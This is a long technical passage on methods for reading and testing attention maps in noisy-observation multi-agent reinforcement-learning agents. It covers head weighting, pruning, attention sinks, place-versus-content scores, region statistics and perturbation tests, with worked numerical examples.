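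### Weighting heads by what they contribute

All the combinations so far treat a weight of 0.20 as equally important in every head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure what each cell adds to the layer's output instead:

$$c_i=\left\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_i^h\,f^h(x_i)\right\|$$

Here $f^h(x_i)$ is the cell's value vector in head $h$ after multiplication by the matrix that joins the heads, and the double bars denote length. Suppose the vectors all point the same way, with length 0.1 in head 1 and length 1 in the other heads. Cell A then contributes 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, and cell B contributes 0.005 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.155. Cell A's value was equal to B's in the mean map and four times B's in the maximum map, but its contribution here is about an eighth of B's.

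The vectors are summed across heads before the length is taken because they can cancel each other. If head 3's vector for cell B pointed the opposite way, it would cancel head 2's, and cell B's contribution would drop to 0.055.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The tokens that mark the ends of passages had very high weights but short vectors, so they contributed little. Common words, which usually carry little information, also tended to have shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vectors but only 0.06 with its attention weight, or 0.69 and 0.28 when special tokens and punctuation are left out. BERT therefore reduces the influence of uninformative words mostly by shrinking their vectors. If DA3-DQN treats noisy cells in the same way, a map of its attention weights would not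 show most of the discounting, however the heads were combined.

The measure can make an uninformative cell look influential. Each head's weights sum to one, so any component that all its value vectors share reaches the output in full, whatever the weights are. That component carries no information about the cells, but it lengthens their vectors. Subtracting the head's average value vector before measuring would largely fix this.

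A long contribution may still make no difference to the action if the later layers ignore its direction. Gradients take those layers into account. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, argue that a simple average distorts the map because heads differ in importance. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, and only then average. For the Q-value $Q_a$ of action $a$, this becomes

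$$g_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\;\alpha_i^h\,\frac{\partial Q_a}{\partial\alpha_i^h}\right)$$

Their earlier method, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplied the gradients by relevance scores passed back from the output instead of by the attention weights. The newer method is easier to apply.

*LeGrad* (2024) notes that gradient weighting makes the map specific to one output. An agent with four actions therefore has four such maps for every scene. To explain why the agent moved up instead of right, a researcher should take the gradient of the difference between the Q-values for up and right.

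Dropping the negative results is a bigger problem in the object-collecting game. A false agent in the cell ahead lowers the Q-value of moving there, because a collision costs a point. If that is its only effect, the formula gives the cell a score of zero, even though the noise may have changed the agent's move. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) proposes keeping the sign or using the absolute value. If the gradients for cell B are 0.1, 1, 1 and −1, the original formula gives 0.026, keeping the sign gives 0.014 and using absolute values gives 0.039. Absolute values are best for studying discounting, because the aim is to measure how much a cell matters, regardless of direction.

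Another option is to remove a head and see what happens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that only interventions of this kind can establish which parts of a network drive its output. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and set it to 0 to remove the head. They also use a cheaper estimate of a head's importance, the average sensitivity of the training loss $L$ to the mask:

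$$I_h=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others from looking unimportant. For an agent, the natural measure of a head's importance is the number of objects the agent fails to collect without it. These losses can serve as weights for averaging the maps, but each one measures the importance of a whole head. A head may be vital only because it attends to the inner ring, and the weighting would also brighten everything else it attends to.

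*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) uses training to select which heads to keep. Each head's output is multiplied by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty is added for every gate that stays open. The gates end up almost fully open or closed, so a researcher can average the heads whose gates remain open. But the network keeps training while the gates close, so the resulting map may no longer describe the original agent.

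The table below applies all these methods to cells A and B. It assumes that gradients are proportional to vector lengths, that removing head 1 loses the agent one object while removing any other head loses it 20, and that training closes the gate on head 1.

| Method | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.05 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.02 | 0.155 |
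| Mean weighted by gradients | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Mean weighted by the cost of removal | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the heads with open gates | 0 | 0.05 |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, as the scales differ.

### Redundant heads and backup heads

The example gives head 1 almost no influence, and heads like that are common. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. In most layers a single head was enough, but leaving only one head in one particular layer lowered the model's score by at least 13.5 points, from about 36. Voita and colleagues used gates to switch off 38 of the 48 encoder heads in a similar model, and its score fell by only 0.15 points.

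The last heads removed in that experiment had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one. Heads that concentrated their weight on one token were generally more important. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which picked out rare words but whose largest weights were low on average. Weighting heads by their largest value, as Ayyar and colleagues do, would therefore have understated that head's importance.

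More recent work also found heads that contribute little. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the number of heads that could be removed without much loss was close to the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features to detect. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head of a language model contributed to the right answer when the model had to find a fact in a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive.

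But an agent may use a head even if removing that head does no harm. Another head may have the same function, or may take over once the first is removed, in which case researchers call it a backup head. Suppose two of DA3-DQN's heads both carry information about objects in the outermost ring. The agent might perform just as well without either one, but would lose that information if both were removed. A map that weights each head by how much performance drops when that head alone is removed would leave the ring dark, even though the agent uses it.

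In the translation model, nearly all of the 96 heads were dispensable when removed one at a time, but Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of heads together across the whole model before quality noticeably suffered. For BERT, the limit was about 40%. Hundreds of heads have too many combinations to test, but four heads have only 16, including all heads present and none.

Setting a head's output to zero may also disrupt the later layers, which never received such an input in training. Activation patching, which Tan and colleagues describe, avoids this by replacing the head's output with the output the same head produces for a slightly altered input. If the alteration is a false object in the noisy ring, the change in the Q-values shows how much of the object's effect passes through that head.

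### One readable head among 56

The 2022 agents were small. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) looked for readable heads in a far stronger agent that also plays on a grid. In Generals.io, two players expand over a board of up to 23 × 23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only their own cells and the immediate neighbours of those cells. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of the public ladder during a two-month trial, and it beat the two strongest human players.

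Its network has seven layers of eight heads, or 56 in total, and its tokens stand for blocks of 3 × 3 cells. Most heads had no clean interpretation. The apparent role of many also changed when the game did, for instance after the first contact with the enemy, so a label based on one scene may be wrong for the next. (A head in DA3-X can't change roles like this, because its scores are fixed.)

One head in the sixth layer was different, since its weights seemed to track the hidden enemy general. Straka and colleagues checked this over 2,048 games by comparing the block with the highest weight with the general's true position:

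| Phase of the game | Peak on the right block | Peak within one block | Average distance in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |

A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time and within one block 12% of the time. The middle-phase result is impressive, and 1.5 million turns of play rule out luck, even though this head was the best of 56. But random guessing is a weak baseline once the enemy has appeared, because the direction of first contact is a strong clue. The 94% result is less surprising because the input then marks the general's position.

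An average over all the heads would hide most of this. If the head gave 30% of its weight to one block while the other 55 heads spread theirs evenly over the network's 67 tokens, the block's mean weight would be 0.020, against an even share of 0.015. Uneven weights in the other heads could easily mask that difference.

The example also shows that attention differs from trust. Before the general is revealed, the head's highest weight often falls on a block that the agent can't currently see. The weight appears to reflect where something important might be. In the noisy grid world, a head could likewise attend strongly to an unreliable cell because a wall or an agent there would matter, whether or not the agent believed what the cell showed.

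The researchers say their results support reading the head as a representation of where the general might be, but don't establish its causal role in the policy. The architecture gives a reason for this caution, because the weights come from a token whose final state goes only to the part of the network that predicts who will win. The part that chooses moves uses the board tokens, so information this head collects can affect the moves only if it passes to those tokens in the one remaining layer.

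### Gates that change with the scene

Some recent networks do the combining themselves. Seeker, a robot vision module that Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, trained on human demonstrations, divides a camera image into 14 × 14 patches and reads them with several heads. It then gives every head a weight that depends on the task, the state of the robot and what the head has found:

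$$\omega_h=\operatorname{softmax}_h\bigl(\langle C_h,\phi_g(\bar Q_*)\rangle\bigr),\qquad \tilde C=\sum_h\omega_h C_h,\qquad \tilde A=\sum_h\omega_h A_h$$

$C_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $A_h$ is its attention map. $\bar Q_*$ is the average of the heads' queries, $\phi_g$ is a learned matrix, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Unlike the gates of Voita and colleagues, which stay the same for every input, these gates can favour one head while the robot reaches for an object and another while it puts the object down.

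The same gates combine the outputs and the maps, so the combined map reflects the mixture that the network uses. A head with a gate near zero contributes almost nothing to either. The earlier bound also becomes more useful, because $\omega_h A_h$ can't exceed $\tilde A$ for any patch. A dark patch can therefore have a high weight only in a head whose gate is near zero. The gates don't correct for the lengths of the value vectors, so a bright patch may still contribute little to the output.

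Seeker reads the image three times, and each of the first two readings changes the query for the next. The final map doesn't show those changes. But Zhuang and colleagues then use the map to restrict what a separate robot policy sees. They draw a box around the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the weight and give the policy only that part of the image. A patch outside the box can't affect this policy directly, however the heads work. They don't crop the view from the robot's second camera. With 100 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 62.6% of simulated trials, against 42.6% for the best comparable method. On real robots under changed lighting or backgrounds, it succeeded in 60%, against 20%.

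These gains show that the maps usually kept what the robot needed, though the gates may not have been the reason. Training on actions alone tended to produce broad maps, and narrowing them required a second stage that trimmed attention outside a smaller box.

### How to report the heads

For an agent with four heads and one layer, a paper has little reason to print only the mean. Four small maps on one colour scale take up hardly any more space, and they would have shown whether a single head attended to the outermost ring under graded noise. Each map should come with the read-out token's weight on itself and the head's total weight on each ring. If a paper has room for just one map, it should also report the highest weight that any head places on a cell in each ring.

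For larger networks, researchers need to select heads, and they should choose the selection rule before looking at the maps. Choosing the head with the largest contribution is unreliable. When Kobayashi and colleagues used that rule to match words between German and English sentences, the chosen head had an error rate of about 24% to 26% in four training runs and 77.5% in the fifth, so a researcher who had trained only one network could have been badly misled.

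What else a paper should report depends on its claim:

| Claim | Evidence about the heads |
|---|---|
| No head attends to the noisy ring | The maximum over heads, in scenes with and without objects in that ring |
| The agent gives a noisy ring less influence than its clean twin does | Weights and contribution lengths for every head of both agents |
| The ring affects the choice of action | Gradients of the difference between two Q-values, with absolute values |
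| One head is responsible for watching the ring | The effect of removing that head alone and together with others |

The heads of twin agents can't be matched by number, because training starts from random values. Head 2 of the clean agent has no special connection with head 2 of the noisy one, so averaging several agents head by head would be meaningless. One solution is to sort each agent's heads by their total weight on the outermost ring. For the design with a random set of noisy cells, it is simpler to average the logarithms of the weights over the heads before computing $D$. This needs no matching, and the softmax denominators still cancel, which they wouldn't if the weights were averaged before taking logarithms. But logarithms exaggerate differences between tiny weights, so that a drop from 0.0005 to 0.00005 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.05. The four plain maps should therefore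 appear next to the result.

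## Comparing regions and spotting misleading patterns

Even with all four heads printed, a reader can only compare colours in one scene. To claim that training under noise lowered the weight on a ring, a researcher needs numbers from many scenes and several trained agents. Other causes can also darken a ring or brighten a cell, including some unrelated to how useful or reliable the cells are.

### From a picture to a measurement

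The researcher should first fix a set of scenes, perhaps a few hundred, and feed the same ones to every agent. For a region $R$ with $n_R$ cells, two figures are useful in each scene:

$$T_R=\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i,\qquad e_R=\frac{T_R/n_R}{1/N}$$

$T_R$ is the region's total weight, and $N$ is the number of tokens, which is 50 for a 7 × 7 window plus its read-out token. An even share of the weight is then 0.02 per token, and $e_R$ is the average weight of the region's cells divided by that share. A value of 1 means the region's share of the weight equals its share of the tokens.

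The next step is to average over scenes, then over the agents in each training run, and then to compare runs. A thousand scenes can be enough to measure one agent's map very precisely, but they don't show whether a second training run would have produced the same map. The 2022 experiment had ten runs with six agents each, but it provides only ten independent measurements because the six agents in a run learned on the same board and affected one another.

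A convenient way to compare noisy agents with clean ones is to divide the outermost ring's total by the inner ring's total in each run and take the logarithm. With ten noisy and ten clean runs, the two averages must differ by about 0.94 times the standard deviation between runs to pass the usual 5% test. If that standard deviation is 0.3, meaning that the ratio typically varies by about 30% from run to run, the smallest fall in the ratio that would pass is about a quarter.

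Few studies of agents go this far, but Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) came close in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*. They trained agents on three versions of Pong and evaluated 50 agents per version. They labelled the pixels of every ball, paddle, wall and score in 150 frames, and measured how relevant each object was to the agent's choice of action. These agents have no attention layer, so the relevance scores come from tracing the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Successfully trained agents ended up with similar relevance profiles, a pattern that a single heatmap can't show. The agent's own paddle became relevant late in training, as the score rose, so researchers should compare noisy and clean agents at the same stage of learning.

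Beylier and colleagues (2025) used only frames in which all the objects were present and none overlapped. That is sensible for comparing two balls, but for a noisy ring it would be a mistake, because it would leave out the scenes in which the ring is empty. They used a fixed set of 50 frames and found similar results when they drew new frames for each evaluation. That is reassuring for Pong, where frames look much alike, but a board with three rooms probably needs more frames.

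### One map, several ratios

The graded-noise heatmap in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* shows how much the choice of figure matters. The last column gives the ring totals for the agent trained without noise.

| Ring | Cells | Mean weight per cell | Multiple of even share | Ring total | Ring total, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
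| Outermost | 24 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 14% | 14% |
| Middle | 16 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 29% | 18% |
| Inner | 8 | 0.066 | 3.3 | 53% | 57% |

An inner cell gets 11 times the weight of an outermost cell, but there are three times as many outermost cells, so the inner ring as a whole gets only 3.7 times the weight of the outermost ring. The outermost ring, which is the noisiest, still gets one seventh of the total weight. That share is not negligible, but someone who sees the ratio of 11 in the heatmap could easily conclude that the ring hardly matters.

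Both ratios are correct, and they answer different questions. If one cell changes, the ratio of 11 is the right guide to how much more an inner cell moves the output (assuming value vectors of equal length and small changes). If all the cells of a ring change in the same way, their effects add up and the ratio is 3.7. Flip noise falls between these cases, because the cells change independently and their effects partly cancel. For $n$ independent changes of equal size, the typical combined effect grows with the square root of $n$:

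$$\frac{0.066\times\sqrt{8}}{0.006\times\sqrt{24}}=\frac{0.187}{0.029}\approx 6.4$$

So if flips were equally frequent in both rings, those in the inner ring would disturb the output about six times as much as those in the outermost ring. In the graded-noise condition, flips are four times as frequent in the outermost ring, which narrows the gap.

Discounting shows only in the comparison with the clean agent, where rounding can hide small differences. A printed average of 0.006 can stand for anything from 0.0055 to 0.0065, so the outermost weight could have fallen by up to 15% without changing the printed figure.

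The choice between averages and totals also comes up for objects in a picture. In 2024 Beylier and colleagues averaged an object's relevance over only the pixels where it was non-zero, and in 2025 they summed it over all of the object's pixels. A sum favours large objects. An average over the non-zero pixels is worse for measuring discounting, because it can hide that most of a region has no influence. If 22 cells of a ring had zero relevance and the other two had 0.066 each, the ring would appear as important per cell as the inner ring in the table. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so this can't happen with a plain attention map, but it can happen once someone has set the low weights to zero.

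A second metric in the 2024 study measures how much of the relevance belongs to neurons that respond only to a particular combination of objects. An object counts as part of the combination if its relevance is more than a quarter of the highest object's relevance. A similar metric for attention heads could show whether one head covers the outermost ring alone or always together with the inner ring, which can't be determined from the ring averages.

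### Noise changes what the ring displays

Comparing a noisy agent with a clean one can also mislead, because noise puts false objects in the window. If cells with objects draw more weight than empty ones, the noisiest ring will gain weight even though the network hasn't changed.

The effect can be large. Suppose an object scores 2 higher than an empty cell, as in the four-cell example near the start, which multiplies its share by $e^2$, or 7.4. At a density of 5%, the outermost ring displays 1.2 objects on average in a clean view and 5.5 under graded noise. Adding up the exponentials for its 24 cells gives

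$$\frac{5.52\times 7.39+18.48}{1.2\times 7.39+22.8}=\frac{59.3}{31.7}=1.87$$

The inner ring shows 0.4 objects in a clean view and 0.76 under noise, so the same calculation gives 1.22 for that ring. The outermost ring's weight relative to the inner ring's would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.5 even in an agent that had learned nothing about noise.

In the printed maps, this relative weight per cell rose only from 0.085 to 0.091. If each map shows the kind of view its agent trained on, as seems likely, an unchanged network would have reached about 0.13 under these assumptions. The noisy agent's weight would then be about 30% lower than it would have been without discounting. So noise may have changed the weights even though the profiles are nearly identical, because the false objects could have cancelled out a real decrease.

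To fix this with little extra work, the researcher should show both agents every scene twice, once clean and once with noise added, and report the attention weight on displayed objects, agents, walls and empty cells separately for each ring.

### Place or content

Averages sorted by content can also separate two things an agent might learn. It might turn down a place, whatever appears there, or it might stop reacting to a certain kind of content. In a network like DA3-X, which adds a cell's content and its position embedding before computing the key, the attention score splits into two parts:

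$$s_i=\underbrace{\frac{q\cdot(x_iE\,W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{\frac{q\cdot(p_i\,W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{place}}$$

Here $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys and $p_i$ is the position embedding of cell $i$. Many transformers rescale each token first, which makes the split only approximate. With DA3-X, a researcher can avoid this approximation by listing each head's 392 scores for a 7 × 7 window and averaging over the eight possible patterns at each cell.

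The following invented scores show why the split matters. Each window again has four cells, and distance plays no role.

| Agent | Inner, object | Inner, empty | Outermost, object | Outermost, empty | Outermost ring's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Turns down the outermost ring | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 12% |
| Stops favouring objects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The agent that stops favouring objects has the same ring shares as its clean counterpart, so comparing only ring totals would miss that its weight on each displayed object has fallen from 0.44 to 0.25. The same change may have occurred under graded noise, where objects no longer drew extra weight in the one printed scene. Each head's 392 scores would show whether the content part had shrunk.

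Mott and colleagues split the attention score in their Atari agents into a "what" part and a "where" part. The network matches 8 of the 72 numbers in each query against features of the picture and the other 64 against a fixed pattern that encodes location. For each location on the screen, they subtracted the "where" part of the score from the "what" part, limited the result to between −ln 10 and ln 10, and multiplied it by the attention weight. A difference of ln 10 means that one part multiplies the weight by ten times as much as the other. Red marks places that draw attention mainly through their content, and blue marks places that draw it mainly through their location.

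In the racing game Enduro, one attention head used both "what" and "where" to scan the horizon, then switched to "what" as it began to track a car. Another mostly used "where" to watch a spot ahead of the player's car. If a noisy ring were dark on the heatmap because of "where", that would suggest the agent had reduced its attention to the location itself.

These colours can mislead because adding the same number to every cell's score changes the difference between "what" and "where" but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Suppose the "where" part is 5 everywhere and the "what" part is 2 for an object and 0 for an empty cell. The map is entirely blue, although all the variation in the weights comes from content. Subtracting each part's average over the window before comparing them fixes this. The "what" part may also not be purely about content, since the layers that produce the keys can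 pick up traces of location.

Motokawa and Sugawara took a similar approach with *eDA3-X*, which distinguishes standard, positional and class attention (the last presumably named after the classification token). It also analyses positional attention separately for each input channel. This suits flip noise well, because the noise acts on agents, objects and walls separately.

### Attention sinks

A bright cell can be as misleading as a dark ring, because trained transformers often put a lot of attention weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. Such a token is called an attention sink, and in language models it is usually the first token of the text.

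The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, the same constraint behind the surplus heads described earlier. If no input is relevant to a head, spreading its weight evenly would add an average of irrelevant material to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how language models learn to avoid this by putting the head's spare weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the output hardly changes.

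*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, traces this explanation to an earlier paper, *Quantizable Transformers*, which pointed out that a softmax weight can reach zero only if another score is infinitely higher. The survey also covers an account based on variance, in which widely spread scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on a single token. This account doesn't explain why that token would be one that carries little information.

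The best evidence for the role of the softmax comes from *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026). It proves that on a task where a model has to respond only to a trigger, a softmax model with low error must have a strong sink at every non-trigger position. In one-layer, one-head models, nearly all the weight at those positions went to the first token, with negligible variation over 1,000 test examples. When the researchers replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, and changed nothing else, the model was about as accurate and had no sink. This is convincing for tasks that sometimes require a head to do nothing. The theorem doesn't apply directly to DA3-X, because an agent's read-out token has to produce Q-values at every step, but one of DA3-X's heads may still have nothing to do in a given scene.

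An attention head that detects only other agents might score an agent 7, an empty cell 0 and the read-out token 4. With no agent in view, the read-out token gets 53% of the weight and the outermost ring gets 23%. If the read-out token scored 0 instead, the ring would get 48%. The head scores all empty cells the same in both cases, but the read-out token acts as a sink in the first and roughly halves the ring's weight. A researcher who compared an agent that has a sink with one that doesn't could mistake the ring's lower weight for discounting.

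An attention sink shrinks all other weights in a head by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between regions that don't contain it. This is a good reason to compare rings by their ratio within each head.

Vision transformers also have attention sinks, and *EDIT* (2025) uses an encoder-decoder architecture to reduce them. If the sink is an image patch instead of an extra token, the heatmap has a bright spot on that patch even though it may contain nothing important.

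### The bright cell above the agent

The cell above one agent in the 2022 heatmaps may be an example. It received between 0.099 and 0.118 of the attention regardless of what else was in view, which is five to six times what each cell in a 7 × 7 window would get if attention were spread evenly.

The figure is less odd than it looks, because the inner ring of the clean agent's heatmap averages 0.071. The cell above therefore got about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as a typical neighbouring cell. The open question is why it got more than the cells to the left, to the right and below.

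A sink would explain this, since one cell would work as well as another, but a cell would be a poor sink in this network. If nothing rescales the tokens, an object adds the same vector to a cell's value wherever the cell lies. A head that puts its spare weight on the cell above would therefore pass on any object there, with a large weight. The read-out token would be a much better sink because its content is the same in every scene. So would the agent's own cell, which presumably always shows the agent. Under graded noise, those two tokens together received only about 0.04 of the weight, so the mean map for that agent shows no sign of a large sink where one would most likely form.

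A head could still use the cell above the agent as a sink if its value matrix discarded the cell's content. The cell's steady weight doesn't show whether this happens. If the cell was empty in every printed scene, its score was the same each time, and its weight could change only through the scores of the other cells. A sink for idle heads should also lose weight when something important comes into view. In the earlier example, the read-out token's weight falls from 53% to 5% when one agent appears. The cell above the agent showed no such drop, although the printed scenes contained other agents.

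A simpler explanation is that this agent had learned to move up more often than in other directions, perhaps because of where it usually worked on the board, and so had more use for the cell above. Two checks could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to compute the cell's value vector for all eight patterns, since a sink's vectors should be close to zero or nearly identical. The second is to compare all the agents from all ten runs. If each agent attends most to the cell in the direction it moves most often, that cell is probably not a sink.

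### A change of 0.022

The changeable query of DA6-X, Motokawa and Sugawara's 2023 network, seems to improve performance. When both networks received the agent's position, DA6-DQN collected 457 objects and DA3-DQN collected 411, with a spread of about 25 around each. Similarly, when Mott and colleagues replaced the changing queries in their Atari agent with learned but fixed ones, the median score over seven games fell from 541% to 275% of the human score, though the fixed-query agent did better at Seaquest.

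The heatmaps are harder to interpret. One agent's attention weight on a neighbour fell from 0.128 in one region of the board to 0.106 in another, and Motokawa and Sugawara took this as a sign of learned coordination.

They also showed the agent the same two objects in both regions without the neighbour. The nearer object's weight rose from 0.177 to 0.229 and the farther one's from 0.089 to 0.197, but the agent walked to the nearer object both times. So moving the agent to the other region changed the objects' weights by 0.052 and 0.108 without changing its choice. The 0.022 change in the neighbour's weight is small by comparison.

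The two objects' higher scores could account for the whole drop in the neighbour's weight, with no change in how the agent scored the neighbour. Together, the objects drew 0.266 of the attention in the first region and 0.426 in the second, which left 0.734 and then 0.574 for everything else. If the neighbour's own score had stayed the same, its weight would have fallen in roughly the same proportion as that remainder, from 0.128 to about 0.10, and the printed value is 0.106. This calculation is only rough because it treats the combined map as if it came from a single head.

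In another test, the agent also received the positions of all the objects on the board. With seven more objects to the right, just outside its view, its attention weight on a neighbour doubled from 0.062 to 0.124, and it moved right along with the neighbour instead of going left. Motokawa and Sugawara attribute the high weight to competition with the neighbour for the same objects. The increase is larger than the drop of 0.022. But the agent gave way to a highly weighted neighbour in the earlier test and followed one in this test, so the weight alone doesn't predict which it will do.

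How consistent would the results have to be for a difference of 0.022 to count? The same trained network gives the same weights every time it sees the same scene, so repeating the scene adds nothing. What matters is how much the difference varies between networks from separate training runs. Motokawa and Sugawara had three runs. For an average difference of 0.022 to pass a 5% test, the standard deviation of the three differences must satisfy

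$$s<\frac{0.022\times\sqrt{3}}{4.30}\approx 0.009$$

where 4.30 is the threshold of the t-test for three measurements. With ten runs, a standard deviation of up to 0.031 would be enough. The paper gives no spread for the weights, only for scores such as the number of objects collected. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that the lack of a quantitative evaluation "may be fatal in critical applications" such as self-driving, and they named one as their next step. It would need the neighbour's weight relative to the objects' weights, measured over many pairs of matching scenes. Each run has two agents with this agent's task, so three runs would provide six agents to measure, but still only three independent results.

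## Testing the map by changing what the agent sees

Measuring attention weights over many scenes and training runs can establish that an agent gives a noisy ring little attention, but not that the ring has little effect on what the agent does. Testing the effect requires changing the ring and observing whether the agent's actions change.

Five useful tests are listed below in order of strength. The strongest changes the agent's view in the same way that training did, and the weakest changes the network instead of the view.

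### Redrawing the noise

A simulator stores the true state of the board, so a researcher can corrupt the same moment as often as necessary:

1. Let an agent that trained with noise play, and record a few hundred moments, each with its true state and its noise.
2. For each moment, keep the true state and the noise in the other rings, and draw new noise for the ring under test, say 100 times.
3. Give the agent all 100 views and record the action with the highest Q-value each time.

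If $p_a$ is the share of draws in which the agent chooses action $a$, the chance that two draws lead to different actions is

$$C=1-\sum_a p_a^2$$

An agent that moves up in 90 draws and right in 10 has a $C$ of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.18. The average of $C$ over all the moments measures how often noise in this ring alone changes what the agent does.

Redrawing the noise in an agent's observation produces an input that could have come up in training, because the environment drew the original noise at random. This avoids the usual objection that an altered input is unnatural. Blurring a spot on the screen or painting over an object produces a picture that the game could never draw, and the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise this problem in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and recommend changing the state of the game instead of its pixels. Redrawing the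 noise avoids the problem without changing the state. It is also a large change. At a flip probability of 0.2, two draws for the outermost ring of a 7 × 7 window differ in about 23 of its 72 entries.

For the pure-noise ring in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise*, $C$ should be zero because the ring carries no information. The test needs no attention layer, so it could also be run on plain DQN, whose score barely dropped because of the ring. The scores leave open whether DQN ignored the ring or followed false objects only when all the clean cells were empty. Redrawing the ring only when those cells are empty, about 9% of the time, would show which it did.

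For a ring with a flip probability of 0.2, by contrast, a good agent's $C$ is above zero, because an object displayed there is worth walking towards when nothing nearer is in view, even though it is probably not really there.

If the agent has a memory, redrawing only the current noise misses the effect of earlier noise on that memory. To capture it, the researcher has to replay part of the episode with new noise at every step while forcing the agent to take the recorded actions.

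### Smaller and cruder changes

To find out which cell mattered, the researcher can flip one entry at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, instead of redrawing a whole ring. A 7 × 7 window has 48 cells around the agent with three entries each, so each moment takes 144 altered views. Plotting the effect of each flip gives a second heatmap, which shows effects instead of attention weights. In a noisy ring, the altered views are still ones the agent could normally see, since noise could have flipped any entry there. Single flips miss joint effects, however. If two false objects lie in the same direction, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would make the agent turn around.

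Most single flips leave the action alone, so the shift in Q-values is a finer measure than the share of actions changed. But *Explain Your Move* (2019) warns that a change can shift the Q-values of all the actions together, which has no bearing on the choice between them. Its method therefore applies a softmax first:

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp Q(a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(a')}$$

Adding 0.2 to every Q-value changes neither $P$ nor the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The gap is easier to interpret than $P$.

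A third test restores the true content of the noisy ring, but this may show the agent something new. At a flip probability of 0.2, a ring of 72 entries is free of errors about once in ten million views, and each agent in the 2022 experiment trained on about a million, so it had probably never seen a clean ring. If the agent collects more objects once the ring is clean, the noise was hurting its performance. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because an agent that has learned to discount the ring will go on doing so after the data improves.

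The fourth test adds one object to the view. It covers only one kind of content in one place, so it needs many scenes, but it is the fairest way to compare a noisy agent with its clean twin. A single extra object is normal input for both agents, while redrawn noise would be unfamiliar to the twin because it has never seen any. At a flip probability of 0.2, adding the object should change an ideal observer's Q-values about a sixth as much as it would in a clean ring.

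The last test sets the lowest attention weights to zero, rescales the others to sum to one and lets the agent play. This shows only whether the agent's play depends on what is currently in the low-weight cells. If a false object raises its own weight above the cut-off, the test doesn't remove it. To answer a question about a particular ring, it would be better to set that ring's weights to zero at every step, however high they are.

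Over whole episodes the natural measure is the loss of reward, which Beylier and colleagues express as

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

A value of −1 means the agent's reward fell to zero. This measure doesn't help when the noise is redrawn, because the agent already gets new noise at every step. But the researcher can replace the ring at every step with one recorded at another moment. The replacement looks normal but has nothing to do with the board, so any loss of reward shows how much the agent was gaining from the original ring.

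### Four outcomes

Putting the heatmap next to the redrawing test gives four possible results:

| Weight on the noisy ring | Action rarely changes | Action often changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The map and the behaviour agree. The agent may be discounting the noise, or the ring may simply be too far away to matter. | Influence reaches the action by a route that the map doesn't show, such as long value vectors, an earlier layer or objects that raise their own weight. Many near-ties between actions would have the same effect. |
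| High | The weight has little influence. The ring may contain an attention sink, or the network may discount the cells after weighting them. | The agent relies on the noisy ring. Whether it does so too much depends on how informative the ring is. |

Even the top left result doesn't prove discounting, which takes a comparison with the clean twin.

Here is an example with invented counts. One agent trained with a flip probability of 0.2 in its outermost ring, and its twin trained with a clean view. The researcher tests each on 400 moments, adding the extra object to the kind of view that the agent trained on:

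| Invented result | Noisy agent | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention weight on the outermost ring | 14% | 14% |
| Actions changed by one added object | 16 (4%) | 96 (24%) |
| Average shift in the gap between the two best Q-values | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Actions changed by redrawing the ring's noise | 36 (9%) | not tested |

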